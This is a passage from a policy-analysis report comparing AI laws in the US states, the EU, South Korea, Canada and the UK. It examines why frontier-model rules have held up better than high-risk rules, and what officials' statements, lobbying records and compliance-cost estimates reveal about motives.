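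Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year later. It also singles out developers of very large models regardless of how people use them, so his main objection to SB 1047 would apply to it too. But it burdened developers much less. Silberman and Craig (2025) note that SB 53 left out the mandatory audits and the "kill switch". Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the bill also lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied. The law firm Mintz (2025) observed that the leading AI laboratories did not publicly oppose the final bill, and some companies supported it.

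SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. California has also become more confrontational. On 15 November, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for allegedly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Bonta and a state senator have since introduced a bill to slow AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026).

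### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. The original version required developers to adopt safety protocols before releasing a model and to give those protocols to the authorities, according to IAPP. It allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

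Hochul proposed crossing out the whole bill and substituting text almost identical to SB 53, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported. Legislators negotiated some of their provisions back. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the result:

- The final act has lower fines than the original and omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.
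- It keeps the duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours, much faster than California's usual 15 days.

Hochul signed the act in December 2025, shortly after President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, and signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments also changed the test for a "large" developer from computing power to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The executive order evidently did not stop New York from legislating, although Hochul removed much of what the order's supporters would have disliked in the bill.

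Illinois went further than California and New York with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law uses the same basic template as theirs, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But it also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor to check their compliance every year. The audits begin in 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect, and fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

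Capitol News Illinois (2026) reports that New York requires one audit when a developer first becomes large enough to fall under its law. This is probably a mistake, because both MultiState and Latham & Watkins indicate that New York has no audit requirement. Either way, Illinois restored, with support from both parties, an audit requirement that California had abandoned two years earlier.

### The Utah bill that the White House opposed

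Utah's House Bill 286, sponsored by Republican Representative Doug Fiefia, would have required frontier developers to publish public safety and child protection plans and summaries of their risk assessments, according to the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). It would also have protected whistleblowers. PYMNTS reported that the bill capped penalties at $1 million and passed its committee unanimously.

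On 12 February 2026, the White House sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the bill "unfixable". Days later, the House majority leader moved to "circle" the bill (set it aside), and it never received a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio (2026). Broadband Breakfast later reported that the bill died in the Senate, but Utah Public Radio's account is more likely to be right because it names the legislator who stopped the bill in the House.

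HB 286 was no stricter than SB 53 in most respects, so its content does not explain why it failed. Utah's Republican leaders had more reason than California's Democrats to avoid a fight with a Republican president. Fiefia had not based his case for the bill on AGI either. In the floor debate, he told legislators about a teenager who had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life.

### South Korea, Canada and the United Kingdom

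South Korea's AI Basic Act contains both kinds of rule, with transparency duties for "high-impact" AI and safety duties for frontier models (Eichen, *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*). It took effect on 22 January 2026. The government had rejected calls to suspend the duties (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*), but it promised a grace period of at least a year for investigations and fines (Yoo, 2026), so companies face little risk of either before January 2027. A critical analysis published by IAPP quotes the science ministry as wanting an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The act therefore remains in force, but the government has largely suspended its enforcement for both hiring software and frontier models.

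Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in 2022, mainly concerned "high-impact" systems such as those used in hiring. It lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister, for reasons unrelated to AI, announced his resignation and ended the parliamentary session. The next government chose not to reintroduce the bill, and its AI minister said that Canada should put less emphasis on warnings and regulation. The lapse is weak evidence for the rivalry explanation, but the decision not to revive the bill fits it better.

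The British government announced in July 2024 that it would seek a law governing the developers of the most powerful AI models, but then postponed the bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers wanted to align themselves with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The bill remains postponed even though, like Utah's, it would have affected only a few developers.

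### Whether discrimination rules fared worse

The table compares these laws with a Connecticut act, signed in June 2026, that covers hiring tools, chatbots, synthetic content and frontier models. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) describes the act but misstates Colorado's new duties, so its details on Connecticut may also be wrong.

| Law or bill | Type of duty | Who bears the cost | Rests on claims about very advanced AI | Main pressure | Status |
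|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act | High-risk | Developers, employers, lenders and others | No | Business lobbying, executive order, lawsuits | Replaced before it took effect |
| Canada's bill | Mainly high-risk | Developers and users of AI | Mostly no | End of session, shift towards growth | Lapsed |
| California's SB 1047 | Frontier-model | A few developers | Yes | Industry lobbying | Vetoed |
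| California's SB 53 | Frontier-model | A few developers | Yes | Lobbying, preemption efforts | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier-model | A few developers | Yes | Lobbying, executive order | Softened; starts January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier-model, with audits | A few developers | Yes | Preemption efforts | Starts January 2027 |
| Utah's HB 286 | Frontier-model and child safety | A few developers | Partly | White House memo | No final vote |
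| UK bill | Frontier-model | A few developers | Yes | Alignment with the US | Postponed |
| South Korea's act | Both | A wide range of companies | Partly | Calls to suspend duties | In force, with fines suspended |
| Connecticut's act | Both | Employers and developers | Partly | Preemption efforts | Partly in force |

Among enacted laws, rules on discrimination and other high-risk uses have held up less well than rules for frontier models. Colorado dropped the central duties in its law, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules while keeping its rules for frontier models. No government has yet cut back an enacted frontier-model law, though Hochul negotiated changes to the RAISE Act before signing it.

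The pattern is weaker when bills are included. Of the six measures in the table aimed mainly at frontier models, three became law and three failed. Rules on particular uses of AI can also succeed. Connecticut's act clarifies that employers cannot answer a discrimination claim by blaming software, and Minnesota's nudification ban has survived two requests to block it. Colorado's experience is better evidence that broad duties to prevent discrimination are fragile than that rules on everyday AI are fragile in general.

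Even so, Colorado and the EU weakened enacted laws whose justification has little to do with AGI, and they did so before most of the prominent forecasts came due. This counts against the forecast explanation because it shows that laws can lose support without a failed forecast, though frontier-model laws might still not survive one.

How much these laws depend on AGI is also debatable. SB 53 concerns catastrophes such as an AI-assisted attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and does not mention a date for AGI. But Pritzker signed the Illinois law three months after Anthropic announced Mythos, and alarm about such models may have helped the law pass. If so, several years without a serious incident could make it easier to repeal, much as the forecast explanation predicts.

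### Other differences between the two kinds of law

Frontier-model laws cost less to comply with. SB 53 applies its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of even the smallest one's annual revenue. Colorado's 2024 act allowed fines of up to $20,000 per violation. If a court counted each rejected applicant as a separate violation, a small employer could owe $1 million for 50 applicants. Many more companies therefore had a reason to object to Colorado's act, and chambers of commerce already represented them.

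Costs that fall on a few companies provoke strong opposition only if they are large. This partly explains why frontier-model laws may be less fragile than Patashnik's warning about such costs suggests. Developers that already test their models and publish safety policies can comply with SB 53 fairly cheaply, and they may like a rule that makes their competitors do the same.

A frontier developer also gains very little by moving to another state, because California's rules apply to the models it offers in California. An employer can more easily avoid Colorado's duties by putting new jobs in a state without them. So in the two-government game, m is probably larger for Colorado's act than for SB 53, even if both laws prevent the same amount of harm.

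A more serious problem for the comparison is that California and New York softened their laws before completing them. California went from SB 1047's audits and shutdown requirements to SB 53's disclosures, and Colorado went from a duty of care to notices. Both states ended up with a law based largely on transparency. The main difference is that Newsom vetoed his state's strict bill, while Polis signed his. Had Polis vetoed the 2024 bill and signed the 2026 one, Colorado would appear in the table as a state that passed a modest law and kept it.

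Frontier-model rules also look more durable partly because they are new. Colorado twice changed its law as a start date approached, but the RAISE Act and SB 315 have not yet reached their start dates. Only SB 53 has been in force long enough to cost companies anything, and it took effect less than a year ago.

### How far these cases can settle the question

The table is only weak evidence that the type of rule affects whether a law holds. Of the eight measures that deal mainly with one kind of rule, two cover high-risk AI and six cover frontier models. Three of the eight, all about frontier models, are now law in roughly their intended form. If the type of rule made no difference, there would still be a 36 percent chance that neither high-risk measure was among those three.

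The result is more striking for enacted rules alone. If the EU's two sets of rules are counted separately, governments cut back both sets of high-risk rules and kept all four sets of frontier-model rules. A split this complete would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time. But New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from California, and counting the three states as one case raises the figure to 17 percent. Both percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the pattern was visible before anyone chose which laws to count.

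Comparisons within one government are more informative because the country, the economy and most of the politics stay the same. Of the EU, South Korea and Connecticut, only the EU fits the pattern, because it favoured its frontier-model rules over its high-risk rules. South Korea suspended fines for both, and Connecticut enacted both in a single act.

A better test begins on 1 January 2027, when Colorado's replacement law, New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect. If business groups win another delay in Colorado while New York and Illinois start on time, there will be stronger evidence that high-risk rules are more fragile than frontier-model rules, although the xAI suit will complicate the comparison. If New York and Illinois also postpone their laws, frontier-model rules will have seemed durable largely because they had not yet taken effect.

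## What official texts and lobbying records say about motives

Rules that bind many businesses have so far been easier to weaken than rules aimed at a few developers, but the outcomes alone don't explain why officials acted. Officials gave their reasons in speeches, letters, executive orders and the preambles of laws. Some of what companies requested is also on record and can be compared with what they got.

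### Three meanings of "competitiveness"

Nearly everyone who defends lighter AI rules appeals to competitiveness, but people use the word for three different things. A government may want its country to lead in a technology that matters for military power and political influence. It may want its companies to win customers and investment away from foreign rivals. A company may also want fewer rules because rules cut into its profits, even if it has no foreign competitors.

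Under the AI Act, a German start-up that sells hiring software must check it for bias, and so must an American company that sells such software in the EU. But the American company can grow at home before it has to pay for the checks, while the German one must pay from its first sale. That disadvantage would disappear if the United States adopted the same rule, though the German company might still lobby against the checks to save money. Neither motive has much to do with whether Europe or China leads in AI.

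The rivalry explanation covers national leadership and competition for customers and investment. It doesn't cover a company's desire for higher profits, although the company has good reason to present that desire as a national interest.

### The reasons officials gave

Each of the seven texts in the table below comes from someone who weakened AI rules, tried to weaken them or influenced the people who did. The Colorado entry combines Governor Polis's 2024 signing statement with the open letter that followed it.

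Three of the texts are European. *Draghi's Report* (Draghi, 2024) introduces a study of the EU economy that Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote for the European Commission. In *The Draghi report*, the Commission says that its five-year economic plan, the Competitiveness Compass, builds on Draghi's analysis. The third text is the memorandum in which the Commission explained its Omnibus proposal.

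The American texts are the Paris speech by Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, and two of President Trump's executive orders. Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, and three days later he issued Order 14179 (*Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025). It directed officials to find and undo any policies made under Biden's order that stood in the way of American AI dominance. Order 14365 (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025) targeted state AI laws.

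| Text | Foreign rivals | Other reasons | Quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polis, May and June 2024 | None | Investment, compliance burden, conflicting state laws | "open for business" |
| Draghi, September 2024 | United States and China | Departing start-ups, compliance burden, inconsistent rules | "closing the innovation gap with the US and China" |
| Order 14179, January 2025 | Implied | Barriers to innovation, ideological bias | "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" |
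| Competitiveness Compass, January 2025 | Through Draghi's analysis | Slow growth | "restore Europe's dynamism and boost economic growth" |
| Vance, February 2025 | "Hostile foreign adversaries" | Investment, compliance burden, ideological bias | "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" |
| Omnibus memorandum, November 2025 | None named | Compliance burden, overlapping laws, missing standards, late authorities | "a lack of harmonised standards" |
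| Order 14365, December 2025 | Unnamed adversaries | Investment, burden on start-ups, conflicting state laws, ideological bias | "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" |

None of these officials cited doubts about AGI as a reason for lighter rules. Several expected a great deal from AI. Draghi wrote that the world was "on the cusp of an AI revolution", and Vance compared AI to the steam engine. They wanted lighter rules because they thought AI would be valuable and feared missing out, which is nearly the reverse of the forecast explanation. Vance came closest to doubt when he said that AI "will never replace human beings", but he was making a promise to workers about their jobs and didn't use it to argue against safety rules.

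Draghi's foreword discusses both national rivalry and how well European companies were doing. He wrote that companies trying to grow met "inconsistent and restrictive regulations" at every stage, and that between 2008 and 2021, close to 30 percent of the start-ups founded in Europe that passed $1 billion in value moved their headquarters abroad. Regulation is only one of many problems in his account. European companies also paid two to three times as much for electricity as American companies, and in 2021 they spent €270 billion less than American companies on research and innovation.

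The foreword doesn't mention the AI Act. In the main report, Draghi praised the Act's ambitions but thought its complexity and overlaps with data protection law could hold back European AI, according to heise online's *Draghi competition report*. He also used the Act as an example of excessive precaution, according to Tech Policy Press' *Draghi's European competitiveness report*. He was criticizing its extra duties for frontier models, those trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

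The Irish Times (2026) describes corporate lobbyists and politicians as constantly citing Draghi's report to argue for cutting EU rules of many kinds. Draghi himself was more specific in a September 2025 speech, published as *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025). He said that the AI Act's first rules, including its bans, had caused no major complications, but he wanted the EU to pause the high-risk stage "until we better understand the drawbacks". Two months later, the Commission proposed delaying that stage.

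The Commission estimated that the Omnibus would save between €297 million and €433 million. Even at the higher figure, the direct savings equal less than 0.2 percent of the research gap that Draghi described. The Commission may have expected larger benefits that it couldn't count, or it may have wanted to signal that Europe was becoming friendlier to business.

In the American texts, Trump and Vance both objected to ideological bias in AI, a reason that fits neither explanation. Vance complained about image generators that had depicted George Washington as black. Polis objected that Colorado's act covered discriminatory results even if nobody had intended them, because he thought discrimination law should normally focus on intent.

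### What a stated reason can prove

Official texts show which reasons officials expected their audience to accept, but they can't show which cause was decisive. A governor who delayed a law to please one large employer would probably still talk about jobs and innovation.

Officials also talk about competitiveness when they tighten rules. The Commission says the original AI Act was meant to "promote innovation" as well as protect health, safety and fundamental rights. All seven texts in the table are linked to efforts to weaken rules, so they can't show whether officials who kept their rules worried less about competition.

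A stated reason deserves more weight when outsiders can check it, or when it embarrasses the person who gives it. The Commission's complaint about missing standards meets both conditions, since the Commission had requested the standards and set the deadline. The complaint was also true. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists seven main draft standards for high-risk AI, and by January 2026 only the one on quality management had been through public consultation. The other six were still working drafts, although the standards bodies hoped to finish by the end of 2026.

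The European Parliament and Council of the EU gave the same reason in the final law's recitals, the numbered explanations before its articles. If the standards bodies meet their target, late standards account for about eleven months of the sixteen-month delay.

These texts do not mention AGI, but that is weaker evidence because officials had few failed predictions to cite in 2024 and 2025. Whether officials later cite missed dates is a better test of the forecast explanation.

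### What companies asked for

Dozens of European start-ups and investors, including the video company Synthesia and the coding company Lovable, called for a pause to the AI Act in June 2025, according to Sifted's *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act*. In July, executives from more than 40 larger companies, including the heads of ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, asked von der Leyen for a "two-year clock-stop" (Euronews, 2025).

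The July letter covered both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The executives complained about unclear and overlapping rules, and said a pause would signal to investors that Europe was serious about competitiveness. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause within days, but four months later the Commission proposed one for high-risk systems.

Trade associations made more technical requests. For some products in Annex I, including machinery, medical devices and radio equipment, the AI Act applies directly alongside existing safety law. For others, the EU writes the AI requirements into each product's own law. In *Digital simplification package AI* (2025), DIGITALEUROPE, which represents technology companies, asked the EU to use the second method for all Annex I products.

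People who sign letters against a law are not a random sample of those it affects. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) reports interviews in which companies and other stakeholders were broadly positive about the AI Act. The paper also reports that companies valued having one set of rules across Europe, though suppliers of high-risk systems had trouble finding out how to comply. These views are compatible with the letters, because a company can support a law and still want more time to prepare for it.

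In early 2025, the US government invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI's submission warned about the Chinese Communist Party, argued that burdensome state laws could benefit China, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Abiri notes that Google similarly described a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome".

OpenAI also cited China in arguing that American developers should be free to train models on copyrighted material. This policy, which OpenAI presented as serving the national interest, would also save it and other AI companies a great deal of money. But fear of China can also lead companies to ask for more controls. In its submission, Anthropic predicted very powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 and asked for tighter controls on chip exports and more government testing of models.

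In Paris, Vance warned that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, it may be trying to protect its own position. A large developer can spread the cost of compliance over more sales than a start-up can. Companies can therefore support regulation for profit, so a company's stance on a rule is a poor guide to whether the rule protects the public.

Disclosed lobbying spending has grown quickly. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, calculated in October 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, a third more than in 2023. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times its 2023 total. The European figure covers all digital laws, so the amount spent on the AI Act is unknown. Neither figure includes money for election campaigns.

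### What companies received

| Request | Result by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Two-year pause of high-risk rules (July 2025 letter) | Delay of 16 months for sensitive uses and 12 months for products |
| Two-year pause of duties for general-purpose models (July 2025 letter) | No delay; the duties began on 2 August 2025 |
| AI requirements for all Annex I products to come through product law (DIGITALEUROPE) | Granted for machinery only; the Commission may limit duplicate duties for other products |
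| Enforcement based on assessing models after the fact (Draghi's 2025 speech) | Duties before release remain |
| Relief from state AI laws (OpenAI) | Congress has not enacted preemption |

The executives made the same request for both kinds of rule, but got most of it for high-risk systems and nothing for general-purpose models. The availability of guidance explains this difference better than lobbying strength does, because the same people signed one letter covering both. The Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, just before the duties for those models began, while companies with high-risk systems had no harmonised standards to follow.

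The number of companies affected may also have mattered. Most of the signatories' companies use AI in products or services, and far fewer develop large models. Mistral does develop them, but its support wasn't enough to secure a delay. Parliament and the Council also kept the computing threshold that Draghi had criticised in 2024.

A government may do what a company asked without having been influenced by the request. Companies tend to ask for things that governments are already considering, and the standards would have been late whether or not anyone had written to von der Leyen. The Commission's reversal between July and November is more suggestive, because it already knew in July that the standards had missed their April deadline. Draghi's speech, further lobbying and growing doubts about the new timetable all came between those dates, and the public record doesn't show how much each contributed.

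OpenAI and supporters of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws both cited competition with China in their requests, but the Senate still removed the moratorium almost unanimously. This shows the argument's limits, since senators could believe the United States was in an AI race with China and still want to protect their own states' laws.

### American pressure on Brussels

Vance told the Paris audience that the Trump administration was troubled by reports of foreign governments "tightening the screws on US tech companies", and that America would not accept this. He criticised the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and said some small firms blocked European users to avoid the cost of data protection rules. Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* reported that Trump and Vance saw EU rules as aimed at American companies such as Apple,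 Meta and Google.

Washington probably demanded weaker EU rules because those rules also bind American companies that sell in Europe. If it had only wanted to win business from Europe, it should have welcomed strict EU rules, since in the two-government game a country gains business when its rival keeps a strict law. Weaker EU rules would help American companies' profits but do less to put the United States ahead of China, though Vance also wanted European governments as partners against authoritarian regimes.

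American officials went beyond speeches, using diplomacy and trade policy to oppose digital rules abroad. In April 2025, the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft code of practice for general-purpose models. In August, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports for countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies. On 24 November, Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked lower steel tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules.

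American pressure cannot have started the EU's turn towards simpler regulation. Draghi's report appeared two months before Trump's election. The Competitiveness Compass, which the European Commission's *One year after Draghi report* (2025) describes as the new Commission's first act, came out about two weeks before Vance's speech. Duball reports in *Deregulation, competition take center stage at AI Action Summit* that some other leaders at the summit also called for deregulation, particularly in the EU. Lutnick made his offer five days after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, though earlier threats may have influenced the proposal.

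The Omnibus also does not match American demands well. The Commission finished the code of practice despite the US objection, and the EU kept its duties for general-purpose models, whose leading developers are mostly American. The European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement* records that the Commission took action against online platforms under the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act between August 2025 and July 2026. American officials attacked these laws most often.

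American pressure may still have made European officials more receptive to businesses' complaints, and that pressure continues. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, plans a further "regulatory deep cleaning" of the EU's digital laws. If the next proposals relax rules that mainly bind American platforms and model developers, the evidence of American influence will be much stronger than it is for the Omnibus.

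### Whether the race is rhetoric

Some scholars doubt that the United States and China are racing to build advanced AI in the way politicians describe. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argues that there is little evidence that China's government has been racing the United States to build superintelligence. He thinks American companies and commentators did much to create the idea of a race, and that acting on it could start one. Lobbying gives this argument some support, because AI companies have invoked China to oppose state safety laws and copyright claims, both of which would cost them money even without Chinese competition.

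The usual reply is that decision-makers believe in the race, whatever its origins. Abiri accepts that even critics of race rhetoric recognise that perceived competition shapes policy. Decisions that involve a sacrifice are better evidence of belief than speeches. The export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 were one such decision, since they hurt a leading American company.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and his critics could both be right, because a company can exaggerate a threat that officials then sincerely fear. European officials' motives are harder to classify, because they speak of Europe as a future leader in AI, but the concessions in the Omnibus went mostly to ordinary businesses.

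How to defend a law depends partly on whether a minister believes the argument about competition with China or is using it as a pretext. Better evidence about China's policies might change the mind of a minister who has sincerely overestimated the race. A minister who is using China as a pretext for helping local companies will just find another argument. In that case, pressure from voters or from groups that benefit from the law is more likely to work.

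## Economic studies of whether AI rules harm competitiveness

Officials who relax AI rules for the sake of competitiveness rely on two economic claims: that the rules cost companies a lot, and that this cost drives away business or stops companies from innovating. In the two-government game, these are claims about c and m. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the Omnibus proposal, states that "the accumulation of rules has sometimes had an adverse effect on competitiveness", citing Draghi's report and an earlier one by Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister. It also acknowledges that there were no reliable calculations of the AI Act's cost to businesses, because most of the Act did not yet apply.

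### What compliance costs one company

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that complying would cost the supplier of a high-risk system no more than about €10,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify some systems. It assumed that the supplier already followed standard business procedures. The Commission still used these figures in 2025.

A higher figure of €23,850 to €40,400 per system also circulates as a Commission estimate. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, gives this range for systems already subject to product-safety and quality-management rules, but cites no Commission document. The range's origin is unclear, since even its lower end exceeds the €17,500 maximum in the Commission's staff paper.

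Critics of the Act have published much higher estimates. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a 2021 press release from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Mueller estimated that the Act would cost a small or medium-sized company with one high-risk system up to €400,000. Much of the disagreement concerns quality management systems, the documented procedures a company uses to design, test and correct its products. Mueller included the cost of setting one up, which is hundreds of thousands of euros according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Commission staff left this cost out because they thought most companies making AI systems already had one.

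Each side may be right about different companies. A medical device maker needs a quality management system anyway, but a five-person start-up selling CV-sorting software probably doesn't have one. The Omnibus now lets most small and medium-sized companies use a simplified version, so Mueller's figure is probably too high for them.

Industry groups still give estimates in the same range. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, puts the initial cost for a company with 50 workers at €320,000 to €600,000, followed by up to €150,000 a year.

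The table applies three of these estimates to two companies that each supply five high-risk systems. One has annual revenue of €2 million and the other €2 billion.

| Estimate | Cost | Share of €2 million | Share of €2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission: €10,000 to €17,500 per system | €50,000 to €87,500 | 2.5% to 4.4% | 0.003% to 0.004% |
| Figure reported by Mills: €23,850 to €40,400 per system | €119,250 to €202,000 | 6% to 10% | 0.006% to 0.01% |
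| Mueller: up to €400,000 | Up to €400,000 for the first system alone | 20% | 0.02% |

Any of these costs would be negligible for the larger company but could wipe out the smaller one's profit. The example is extreme, because few companies that small supply five high-risk systems, and one that did could reuse some paperwork across them. But under every estimate, the cost as a share of revenue is a thousand times higher for the smaller company, because it depends on the number of systems and not on sales.

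Moving abroad would not exempt the smaller company's European sales, so it would be more likely to avoid high-risk uses or sell itself to a larger competitor. High-risk rules may therefore do more to protect big companies from small ones than to push business out of Europe.

Mueller's estimate for the whole economy, €31 billion over five years, averages €6.2 billion a year. That is ten to thirty times the Commission's maximum of €200 million to €600 million a year, which includes verification. CEPS (2021), a think tank that worked on the Commission's cost study, replied that Mueller had apparently applied the cost to all AI investment, although the study assumed that only 10 percent of AI systems would bear it. Correcting this alone would cut Mueller's total by about nine-tenths.

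Even €6.2 billion in compliance costs was only about 0.04 percent of the EU's 2021 output, too little to explain much of Europe's slow growth. Showing that AI rules do serious economic damage would require evidence that they stop companies from investing or launching products.

### What the Omnibus was expected to save

The European Commission added up five items to reach its estimate of €297 million to €433 million a year.

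| Proposed change | Calculation | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| End companies' AI literacy duty | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Delay the high-risk rules until support is ready | 34% of €200 million to €600 million | €68 million to €204 million |
| Give the AI Office more of the supervision | 62 fewer officials | €3.7 million |
| Simplify paperwork for small mid-caps | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
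| Drop the register entry for suppliers that judge their systems not to be high-risk | 1,485 companies × €100 | €148,500 |

At least half of the total comes from the AI literacy duty, and the estimate of €1,000 per company is little more than a guess. In a survey of companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the Act early, 36 percent put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year. The Commission chose a much lower average because large companies were overrepresented in the survey and many employers would train their staff anyway. Parliament and the Council then kept a weaker version of the duty, so companies may not save the full amount.

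The 34 percent comes from the same survey. A fifth of respondents expected their costs to rise by more than 80 percent if standards were missing, 13 percent expected a rise of 50 to 80 percent, and 27 percent expected 20 to 50 percent. The other 40 percent gave no figure. The average is 34 percent only if they are counted as expecting no increase, using 80 percent for the top group and the midpoint for the other two. Excluding them raises the average to about 57 percent and the saving from delay to between €113 million and €340 million.

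The survey could also overstate the cost. It drew only 44 responses, in the second half of September 2025, when many companies were asking for a delay and so had a reason to give high numbers. Either way, most of this saving is temporary, because it comes from avoiding the extra expense of complying without standards.

The Commission calculated that the register entry would have cost each company only €100, for two and a half hours of work at €40 an hour. Its attempt to drop the entry shows that even a duty that costs companies very little can be targeted for removal.

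The larger savings the Commission advertised were for its whole digital package, which also covers data protection and cybersecurity. *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (European Commission, 2025) gives these savings as "up to" €5 billion by 2029, whereas the staff paper gives "at least" €5 billion. According to the staff paper, delaying the high-risk rules could also postpone their benefits for fundamental rights. Officials judged this proportionate without putting a value on those benefits, so the estimate includes the savings but not the postponed benefits.

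### The cost of differing state laws

Americans who want a single federal standard often cite a 2022 estimate by ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation and is affiliated with the Center for Data Innovation. ITIF projected that 50 different state privacy laws could cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years, including at least $200 billion for small businesses.

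This is a poor guide to the cost of AI laws because it concerns privacy laws, which affect nearly every business with a website, and assumes that every state passes one. The relevant cost is what each additional law adds for a company that already complies with the first. The frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois overlap so much that this extra cost is little more than the price of Illinois's annual audit and some legal advice. Differences between hiring laws could cost more in total, because an employer in ten states might need ten versions of its notices and appeal procedures.

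### Early studies of the AI Act

The EU's high-risk rules don't start until December 2027, so economists can't yet measure their effect. They have instead looked at how investors and companies reacted to news that the rules were coming.

*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, is an event study that compares companies' share returns around the Commission's April 2021 proposal with the returns one would normally expect. Companies with both a deeper EU presence and faster AI hiring earned higher returns than others. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI and for companies with compliance experience, and neither size nor lobbying explained it. The paper interprets this to mean that knowing how to operate under EU rules is an asset, which became more valuable when the EU announced new ones.

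This is evidence that investors did not see the Act as a disaster for companies rooted in Europe. But the study compares companies with one another, so it can't show whether the Act was good for them as a group. Established companies might also gain because the rules keep newcomers out, which would be bad for innovation. The study leaves out start-ups because they have no share price. The 2021 proposal also had no chapter on general-purpose models.

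A study in *AI & Society* tracked patents, medical device approvals and venture capital in healthcare AI over six years. It found no significant and sustained change after the EU announced the AI Act, according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. The same article mentions a February 2026 Northwestern University study, which warned that strict requirements could lead European start-ups to move their research elsewhere. The healthcare result is more useful because it measures what happened, but medical devices already faced strict safety rules, so the Act changed less for their makers than it will for sellers of hiring software.

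Venture capital figures need particular care because a single very large deal could make a law look like a success or a failure. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that very large deals made up about 73 percent of the value of AI investment worldwide. In one set of European data for 2025, computing infrastructure received 65 percent of AI venture capital, but only 28 percent when the count was limited to the EU's 27 member states.

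### Evidence from data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has a longer record. Since May 2018 it has restricted how companies collect and use personal data, with large fines for violations. Like the high-risk rules, it applies to companies of all sizes and to foreign companies that serve Europeans.

NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) summarises a study of 97,717 venture deals from 2014 to 2019 by Jia, Jin, Leccese and Wagman. They compared deals in 24 EU countries with deals in the United States. After May 2018, the monthly number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21 percent relative to US deals, and the amount invested fell by 13 percent. The researchers estimated the loss at about $1.6 billion a year. Data-related companies and those raising money for the first time were affected most.

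Other findings in the same study suggest less damage. Deals by European investors did not fall significantly, and the American retreat eased over time. American investors also joined European investors as junior partners more often, and counting only the deals Americans led leaves out this money.

Comparing Europe with the United States can also exaggerate Europe's loss. If each has 100 deals and ten move from Europe to the United States, Europe loses 10 percent of its deals but ends up 18 percent below the American total. Jia and Wagman disclosed support from the Data Catalyst Institute, though the method matters more than the funding.

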